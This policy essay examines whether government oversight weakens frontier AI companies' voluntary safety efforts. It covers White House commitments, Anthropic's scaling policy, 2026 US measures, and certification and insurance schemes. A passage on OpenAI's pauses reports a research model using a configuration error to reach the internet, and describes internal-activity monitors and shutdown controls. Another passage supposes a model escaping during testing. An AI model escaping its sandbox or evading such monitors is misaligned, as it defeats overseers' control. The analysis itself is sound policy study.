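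Existing laws give companies less freedom than a purely voluntary commitment would. Large developers in California must have a safety framework, and those in Europe must meet the AI Act's duties even if they refuse to sign the code of practice. Regulatory markets would likewise make oversight mandatory, but let companies choose among private regulators licensed by the government. A purely voluntary commitment makes more sense for a product whose failure would mostly hurt the company that made it, or customers who knew the risk when they bought it.

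## What AI companies did with and without state pressure

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have made safety promises at governments' request, under legal duties and on their own initiative. No major episode clearly shows companies doing less when governments did more, as we would expect if relying on government weakened private responsibility. Anthropic, the company that most visibly weakened a promise, complained that government had done too little. But there are only a handful of episodes, and most have more than one plausible explanation.

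### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their own models for weaknesses by attacking them (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, and publishing what their models could and could not do. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, and the White House set up no way to check compliance. They intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so a weak federal law could have displaced a stronger promise, but Congress never passed such a law.

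Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%.

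Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.) They scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

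These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether signing changed what they did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The forum may have helped its members comply, since it published technical guidance for them. But its members include the biggest developers, which had more staff for safety work and more reason to publish it. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' practices already matched the commitments better.

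One result does suggest that a public body can prompt private effort. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government, and both did so by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements were possible only because the government had created the institute.

### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments asked companies for a more specific commitment, and 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework. Four more joined later. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 12 companies had adopted a framework by March 2026, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had kept the central promise.

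The practice began eight months before the summit, when Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The White House commitments came two months before Anthropic's framework, but did not ask companies to define dangerous capabilities in advance or to stop if they could not make a model safe.

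The summit may partly explain why nine more companies followed. Their public promise to governments gave them a reason to write a framework and gave critics a commitment to hold them to. They may also have copied the leading developers, or wanted to reassure business customers. Even if the summit prompted all nine, its request carried no penalty, and at least eight signatories still had no framework almost two years later.

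### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If the company could not add them in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

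The promise always had an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

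Anthropic believes its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build stronger safeguards, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these in May 2025, when no American law required them. The company also changed the policy to suit itself. That same month, it expanded the list of malicious insiders whose thefts its new security standard did not have to prevent. In October 2024, it had admitted to minor breaches, such as finishing a set of tests three days late, and had extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

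Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

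Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. It publishes a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and will publicly grade its progress on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it decided to go ahead with them. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

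Anthropic said it made the change partly because its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The inconclusive evidence left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

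Anthropic also blamed politics. It wrote that government action had "moved slowly" and that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need were more than any one company could achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can yet achieve the highest standard of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

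The other obstacle was competition: Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk would cause less outcry than a broken promise. A pause might also have alarmed governments into acting. They also say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the old promise was binding, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more. Anthropic still sets its own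 goals and judges its own progress. But Williams and Freund had always doubted that the company would pause, and they came to think that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would not keep.

### Dependence on the state or the limits of acting alone

Anthropic did rely on government in a sense. It hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, it could work with governments on safeguards that one company could not achieve alone, and it left its plans for those later stages largely undefined. The help did not come, and Anthropic did not keep the promise that depended on it. This looks like the earlier example, in which a company relaxed because it expected inspectors who never arrived.

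This only partly resembles crowding out, because Anthropic's hopes for government led it to promise more. A company that expected nothing from government in 2023 would have had good reason to start with something like the modest 2026 version. The timing doesn't fit either. If public effort had displaced private effort, Anthropic would probably have cut its promise as the federal government became more involved, but it did so after federal interest in safety had faded.

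It also kept the safeguards it could provide alone, such as screening requests about weapons, and gave up promises that depended on competitors or the state. This roughly fits the model of a race between AI teams, in which a team that takes precautions its competitors skip falls behind.

A less flattering explanation is that the promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when a pause was a remote possibility, and became harder to keep. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and it had much more business to lose by stopping. The company might have dropped the promise then regardless of what government had done.

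California's SB 53 may also have contributed. It took effect less than eight weeks before version 3 of the RSP, and because it penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks, it gives them a reason to promise less. If it did contribute, that would be a case of a law displacing a private safeguard. However, Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason for weakening the policy, and it meets its legal obligations through a separate document, so the fine may never have applied to the RSP.

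On balance, the change is stronger evidence of the limits of acting alone than of dependence on the state. Williams and Freund conclude that if Anthropic's problem is that its competitors will not stop, it should be pushing harder for rules that bind them all. Both the company's critics and its defenders could accept that conclusion.

### After SB 53 and the European code

Companies were revising their safety frameworks before these laws could have influenced them much. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025), though he was glad overall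 to see an update that nobody had strictly required.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covered. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that the company might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. If OpenAI dropped the risk because it thought regulators would deal with it, that would be a small example of reliance on government weakening private responsibility. But Krishna was interpreting the change from outside, and a company can also drop a risk because it thinks the danger is small or the tests are poor.

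The clearest change since the laws began to apply is that companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties and their voluntary policies. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a similar legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, risks from models it uses internally. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

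Keeping a company's own goals separate from the legal document could protect voluntary effort. A company that could be fined for missing any published goal would probably publish only easy ones, whereas a separate document lets it aim higher. But if the state can enforce only the legal document, the law sets just a minimum, and the company can still abandon its most demanding promises without a penalty.

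Disclosure has probably improved, at least at Anthropic. Williams and Freund note that its risk reports contain roughly the information that SB 53 and the European code require companies to give to officials. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions. Having to prepare much of this material for officials anyway would have made it easier to publish. But Anthropic traces the idea to a report on its safeguards that it published in May 2025, before SB 53 became law. Williams and Freund also say that no other frontier company explains its decisions in this structured way. If the law were the main cause, we would expect the other large developers it covers to have done the same.

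The laws' effects are also hard to separate from the companies' own practices because the laws are based on those practices. Anthropic says that the principles behind its framework and others like it informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code. A large developer that complied in January 2026 may have been doing much the same thing in December 2025. If so, the law's contribution would be to stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices, and nobody could observe that effect until a company wanted to abandon them.

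### The American measures of June 2026

Until 2026, the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove obligations from AI developers. It changed course after April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave three federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

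Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

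Anthropic had taken its own precautions. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before the launch by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the example it had seen turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

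At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

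The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that it had still not published it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

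State pressure clearly made OpenAI more cautious about this release, though only for 12 days. Its effect on the companies' other safety work is less obvious. Anthropic's experience could discourage care, since months of preparation did not prevent the shutdown. A developer that expected officials to act against it regardless would be close to learned helplessness. But Anthropic regained market access after 18 days and kept arguing its case, so it did not act as though its efforts were useless.

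Secrecy is more likely to reduce companies' safety efforts. A company that does not know which safeguards will satisfy officials has little reason to invest in any particular one, and may do better to spend the money on good relations with the government. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry were yearning for the kind of regulation they had faced under President Biden, perhaps partly for this reason. Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to how officials used that power and wanted them to use it more predictably.

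### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI did something close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had better evidence that the model would behave as intended.

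The company's two reasons were an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. Since 2025, the framework had required safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company had no plans to release it.

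The new safeguards placed a heavy burden on OpenAI. The company now monitors its most capable models with detectors that inspect their internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It also acknowledged long delays to its research.

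A second, wider pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. The pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

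During the September pause, the company also set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. By November, OpenAI was requiring a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

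OpenAI's August announcement mentions no law or government request, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a pause in training. The closest requirement was in the company's own Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards rather than a pause. SB 53 might have made those safeguards legally binding, but only if the rule about "Critical" models counts as part of the framework OpenAI adopted for California.

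State pressure could have had an effect even without a legal duty to act. On 2 August, 16 days before the announcement, the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers. The export-control order against Anthropic had also shown American developers that the US government could take a model off the market. A company with a recent security incident had good reason to act before officials did.

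OpenAI faced other pressures too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and a shortage of computing power that led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, although OpenAI's new monitoring used more computing power.

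OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against Anthropic's claim that a company cannot stop alone without falling behind, because they were short and had a specific purpose. The pause in Anthropic's old policy could have lasted as long as the company lacked adequate safeguards. A company may be able to repair a security system in two weeks without losing the race. OpenAI's competitors did not stop with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

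OpenAI has since made the same argument as Anthropic. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company then proposed common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards worked before exceeding agreed capability limits. It said that pausing had been a competitive disadvantage, and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind.

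### How far the record can settle the question

In the table below, "displacement" means a company did less because government did more, and "reinforcement" means it did more because of government. "Independent action" means the company became more or less careful, but government does not seem to have been the main cause.

| Episode | What government did | What companies did | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
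| **White House commitments, 2023** | Asked for promises but did not check them | Published evidence for about half of the indicators | Unclear |
| **First safety frameworks, 2023** | Had asked for looser promises | Three leading developers wrote frameworks | Independent action |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Asked for frameworks | Nine more companies had adopted one by March 2026 | Reinforcement, on weak evidence |
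| **OpenAI's revised framework, April 2025** | Required nothing | Dropped persuasion and some tests | Unclear |
| **Anthropic's version 3, February 2026** | Little at federal level, though SB 53 had just begun | Dropped the promise to pause and published more | Independent action |
| **SB 53 and the European code** | Required frameworks and reports | Wrote legal documents alongside voluntary ones | Reinforcement of disclosure, otherwise unclear |
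| **Federal measures, June 2026** | Forced a withdrawal and requested a limited release | Complied | Reinforcement of caution about releases, otherwise unclear |
| **OpenAI's pauses, 2026** | Required no pause | Stopped some training and added safeguards | Independent action |

The lack of displacement in the table's last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies announce new safeguards, and critics notice when companies withdraw published promises. But a company that does not hire a safety team because it expects to be regulated will not announce that decision, so the table would miss it.

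The companies also influence one another, so their actions provide less evidence than three independent decisions would. Others modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic's models before it agreed to limit its own.

There is also no good comparison group. Researchers studying deposit insurance could compare thousands of insured and uninsured banks, often in the same towns, but SB 53 applied to all the large frontier developers at once. Developers too small to have its main duties also have smaller safety teams and usually less capable models, so a difference in their conduct might have nothing to do with the law. Comparing the same company before and after a law is little better, because its models were becoming more dangerous over the same period, which is a reason to take more care regardless of the law.

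With so few companies, chance could produce a misleading result even in a perfect comparison. Suppose three developers came under a new law, three identical ones did not, and all three under the law improved more than any of the others. If the law had no effect, chance would produce that result one time in 20. With two developers in each group, it would do so one time in six.

Researchers could improve on this by repeating Wang and colleagues' scoring every year, using evidence from inside the companies as well as published documents. New York's law might also offer a small test when it takes effect in January 2027. Anyone who records now how much each company spends on safety testing, and how many people do it, can see whether those figures fall afterward.

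## Arrangements meant to keep companies responsible under public oversight

The record of AI companies is too short to show how far public oversight weakens private effort. But we can ask who would lose money under a proposed scheme if safety failed, since they would have a reason to keep checking. Three proposals would have private organisations examine AI developers while a government supervises the examiners. Of these, only compulsory insurance makes the examiner pay when a developer it approved does harm, and it works only for harms that an insurer can afford. The riskiest feature of these schemes is legal protection for developers that meet a standard, because a company that has met it may have no reason to do more.

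### Private governance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several private certifiers, each with its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would face an annual audit, and in return victims could not sue it for harm caused by customers misusing its models. This legal protection, called a safe harbour, would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from a company's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

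In Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the safe harbour covers all tort liability (the duty to pay for wrongful injury) in the state that adopts the scheme. The paper limits it to customers' misuse and suggests ways to weaken it further. Protection could end once an incident did $500 million of damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball expects some developers would not join if the protection were only a presumption.

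Developers might all flock to the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. In his example, a certifier quietly agrees to overlook a known weakness in one client's model, and attackers exploit the weakness to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. A second client that did nothing wrong also loses its protection and has to find another certifier. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with a bad reputation. But officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the large developers, since all of them would face lawsuits at once.

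If safety failed under this scheme, the certifier could lose its business but would not have to compensate anyone. A certified developer would lose little beyond its reputation if a customer had misused the model and the developer had not been grossly negligent. Victims would have to recover their losses from whoever misused the model, who could rarely pay for a large disaster.

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general idea but doubts that it would work when the stakes were highest. A developer that thought its next model would transform the world might not care about later lawsuits and could leave the scheme. Government would then have to step in with its own experts. But politicians would have less reason to fund those experts while private certifiers seemed to be handling everyday problems, so Leicht worries that the state's capacity for oversight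 "could atrophy". This is the learned helplessness argument in reverse, since here government loses its abilities by relying on private bodies.

### What became of the bills

SB 813, California's scheme for certifying independent verifiers, began as a bill similar to Ball's proposal. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he made his proposal. Ball wrote that he did not help draft any bill. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version could have used a legal presumption to protect certified developers in civil lawsuits.

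The bill changed considerably before it passed. California Assembly staff described a later version in which a state commission would write two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for best practice. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the final text on 9 September 2026. A summary from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, lists requirements for the verifiers' expertise and independence, and working groups on standards, but no protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, developers have less reason to seek certification, but those that do seek it keep whatever reason they had to exceed the standard.

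Other state legislatures have combined private auditing and public oversight in different ways. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Virginia ordered a study of licensing for auditors.

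The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which influenced Ball, proposed a compulsory scheme. The government would decide what result it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

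Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of a government requiring that an AI model make it no easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each private regulator would then invent its own tests for this and apply them to its clients. Hadfield thinks this arrangement would correct two faults in current practice. Governments know too little to write technical rules, so they leave the details to industry, and companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

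Competition is supposed to make private regulators invest in better and cheaper tests. FINRA, the private regulator that Hassabis used as a partial model, already works under a government agency but has no competitors. In a regulatory market, the agency could close one bad regulator without leaving the industry unregulated, so its threat to do so would be believable. As in Ball's scheme, a failed regulator loses its clients but does not pay the victims. Here, though, the law compels developers to take part, so it does not have to offer them immunity as a reward.

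Hadfield accepts that the system's integrity "rests entirely" on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators. She thinks this would be easier than supervising developers directly, because there would be fewer regulators than developers, the government could demand their data as a condition of the licence, and competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another's false claims.

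She also wants a national register of frontier models, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would tell the government confidentially what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. Businesses that bought access to a model without checking that it was registered would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker has permission to work. Public oversight would then give private buyers a new duty. But the register would set no safety standard, so a buyer who took registration as proof of safety would make the same mistake as the hospital manager who overestimated a certificate.

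### How to pay a private regulator

A government might supplement what private regulators earn from their clients, to encourage thorough work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why the obvious method, paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch, can fail. The paper extends the AI race model that Han and colleagues used to study voluntary commitments.

Each regulator in the model decides whether to buy good detection tools, which cost 1 unit. A careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Companies can see which kind they face. In the cases that matter most, they behave safely under a careful regulator and take risks under a careless one. Bova and colleagues set the government's payment at 1.2 units, which gives the regulator these earnings:

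| When the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company** | −1 | 0 |
| **Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company** | 0.2 | 0 |

When regulators receive a bounty for each catch, a careful regulator pays for its tools but collects nothing, because its clients have become safe. A larger bounty would not change this, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to taking risks. The second scheme pays for deterrence, so a regulator can earn money even when there is nobody to catch.

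The second scheme works less well if companies take risks whatever the regulator does. In the model, two companies compete, and a careful regulator catches both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The regulator therefore expects to earn 1.2 × 0.36 − 1, or about −0.57, and is better off being careless. A payment above about 2.8 would make it worthwhile to be careful, but would also produce strict regulation where the risk was too low to justify it. The scheme also depends on the government finding out what private regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues therefore see these markets as an addition to the government's own monitoring, which has to remain strong.

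### Weil's objection and the case for insurance

Weil, a law professor, thinks both kinds of private oversight have the same flaw. If developers choose and pay their examiners, examiners will compete to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies competed this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for an agency that would approve their securities. The government could punish lenient examiners, but Weil argues that it would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements. If it had that expertise, there would be much less reason to hire private examiners.

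Hadfield would reply that officials can judge results without knowing how to produce them. This is reasonable for frequent harms. An agency can count accidents involving self-driving cars and compare the companies that different regulators supervise. For engineered pandemics, there may be nothing to count until it is too late, so the agency would have to judge the tests themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Weil's objection is therefore strongest for the rare disasters that most concern the supporters of these schemes.

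He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay the resulting claims, while one that charged too much would lose the client. Insurers could hire the same experts as a certifier and refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would require a new assessment. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

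Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks UL's history supports insurance instead. By his account, fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they needed to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down. UL earned its reputation while it answered to these insurers, which would have to pay for its mistakes.

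Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products, which looks like the conflict of interest Weil criticizes. He explains that this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. An AI company's customers have less reason to insist on a strict examiner when the likely victims are strangers.

Insurance cannot cover the worst cases. Weil notes that Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any group of insurers could pay. An insurer facing a possible loss on that scale has no more reason to be careful than a paid certifier, because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. Weil would therefore keep public oversight for extreme risks and make insurers disclose their assessments and answer for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that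 one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must. That would give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

Compulsory insurance also adds little to the money victims can collect from a rich developer. Suppose the earlier developer with $100 billion to lose must buy $2 billion of cover. Victims could already have collected that $2 billion from the developer. The policy moves the first part of the loss to the insurer, which slightly weakens the developer's incentive to prevent harm unless the insurer monitors it closely enough to compensate. For a start-up with $50 million, the same policy would make about 40 times as much money available to victims, and the insurer would have a strong reason to check a company that otherwise had little to lose.

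### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's monitoring prevents more harm than the moral hazard of being insured causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines when this happens. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because market pressure to prevent them is weakest.

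Insurers do not always use that opportunity. Some have charged too little to win customers, or have cut their own losses by encouraging clients to comply only superficially and hide information. Trout says the best results have nearly all come from mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. Specialists can also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly, and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

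Weil and Trout disagree about competition among insurers. Weil expects it to produce accurate prices, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money. Trout points out that in a new market insurers may accept those losses to gain customers and collect data. Competing insurers also have less reason to pay for safety research, because a rival can offer lower prices to the clients that the research has made safer. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the AI industry. The disagreement matters most for rare disasters, since an insurer that charges too little to cover them could stay profitable for decades before one occurs.

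A law that only required AI companies to buy insurance might achieve little. Trout describes a poor version that applies to many companies and many small harms, requires only about $100 million of coverage, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers could satisfy it through captives, which are insurance companies they own. Then no outside insurer would lose money if a developer's safety measures failed.

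Trout's better version would require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophic risks, and would ban captive insurers. Insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million voluntarily, so the government would have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer or threaten to make insurance companies share the risk.

Even a good insurer might not push the whole industry to improve. Under the law of negligence, a company usually has to pay only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge this by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer would want the worst of them to catch up. But if it helped the best improve further, it might raise the standard that courts applied to all its clients. Trout argues that strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it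 causes however careful it was, would avoid this problem.

Insurers also struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but they, like governments, did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

Trout acknowledges that effective private regulation could keep the state from developing its own expertise, but thinks that private regulation and government can also support each other. Insurers have sometimes developed or tested a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags. A government could reduce the risk to its expertise by having its own staff examine a sample of insured developers each year, which would maintain their skills and let them judge how well the insurers were doing their job.

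### How legal protection can displace care

Shavell's result that a safety rule never reduces care holds only if companies that follow the rule remain liable. That condition fails under a safe harbour, and also under a complete compliance defence, which lets a company avoid liability by showing that it met an official standard.

Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model could do $10 billion of harm, which the developer is rich enough to pay. The chance of this is 3% without precautions and 2% if the developer spends $50 million to meet a certifier's standard. Another $40 million of monitoring would cut it to 1%. The table shows what the developer would spend on precautions and expect to pay in damages, in millions of dollars:

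| Legal position | No precautions | Standard only | Standard and monitoring | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer pays for all harm** | 300 | 250 | 190 | Standard and monitoring |
| **Same, but certified developers pay nothing** | 300 | 50 | 90 | Standard only |
| **Same, but certified developers pay half** | 300 | 150 | 140 | Standard and monitoring |
| **Developer pays for a fifth of the harm** | 60 | 90 | 110 | No precautions |
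| **Same, but certified developers pay nothing** | 60 | 50 | 90 | Standard only |
| **No lawsuits and no required standard** | 0 | 50 | 90 | No precautions |

A developer that must pay for all the harm buys the monitoring, because spending $40 million saves it $100 million in expected damages. Once certification protects it completely from liability, the monitoring saves it nothing, so it does only what the standard requires, and the expected harm doubles from $100 million to $200 million. The developer is as conscientious as before, but the law has removed its financial reason to take further care.

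The same safe harbour makes the public safer if lawsuits were already a weak threat. A developer that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm would rather take no precautions, but it will meet the standard in exchange for full protection. Halving its liability would not persuade it, because meeting the standard would then cost it $70 million in total, compared with $60 million for taking no precautions. This fits Ball's expectation that weaker protection would attract fewer developers.

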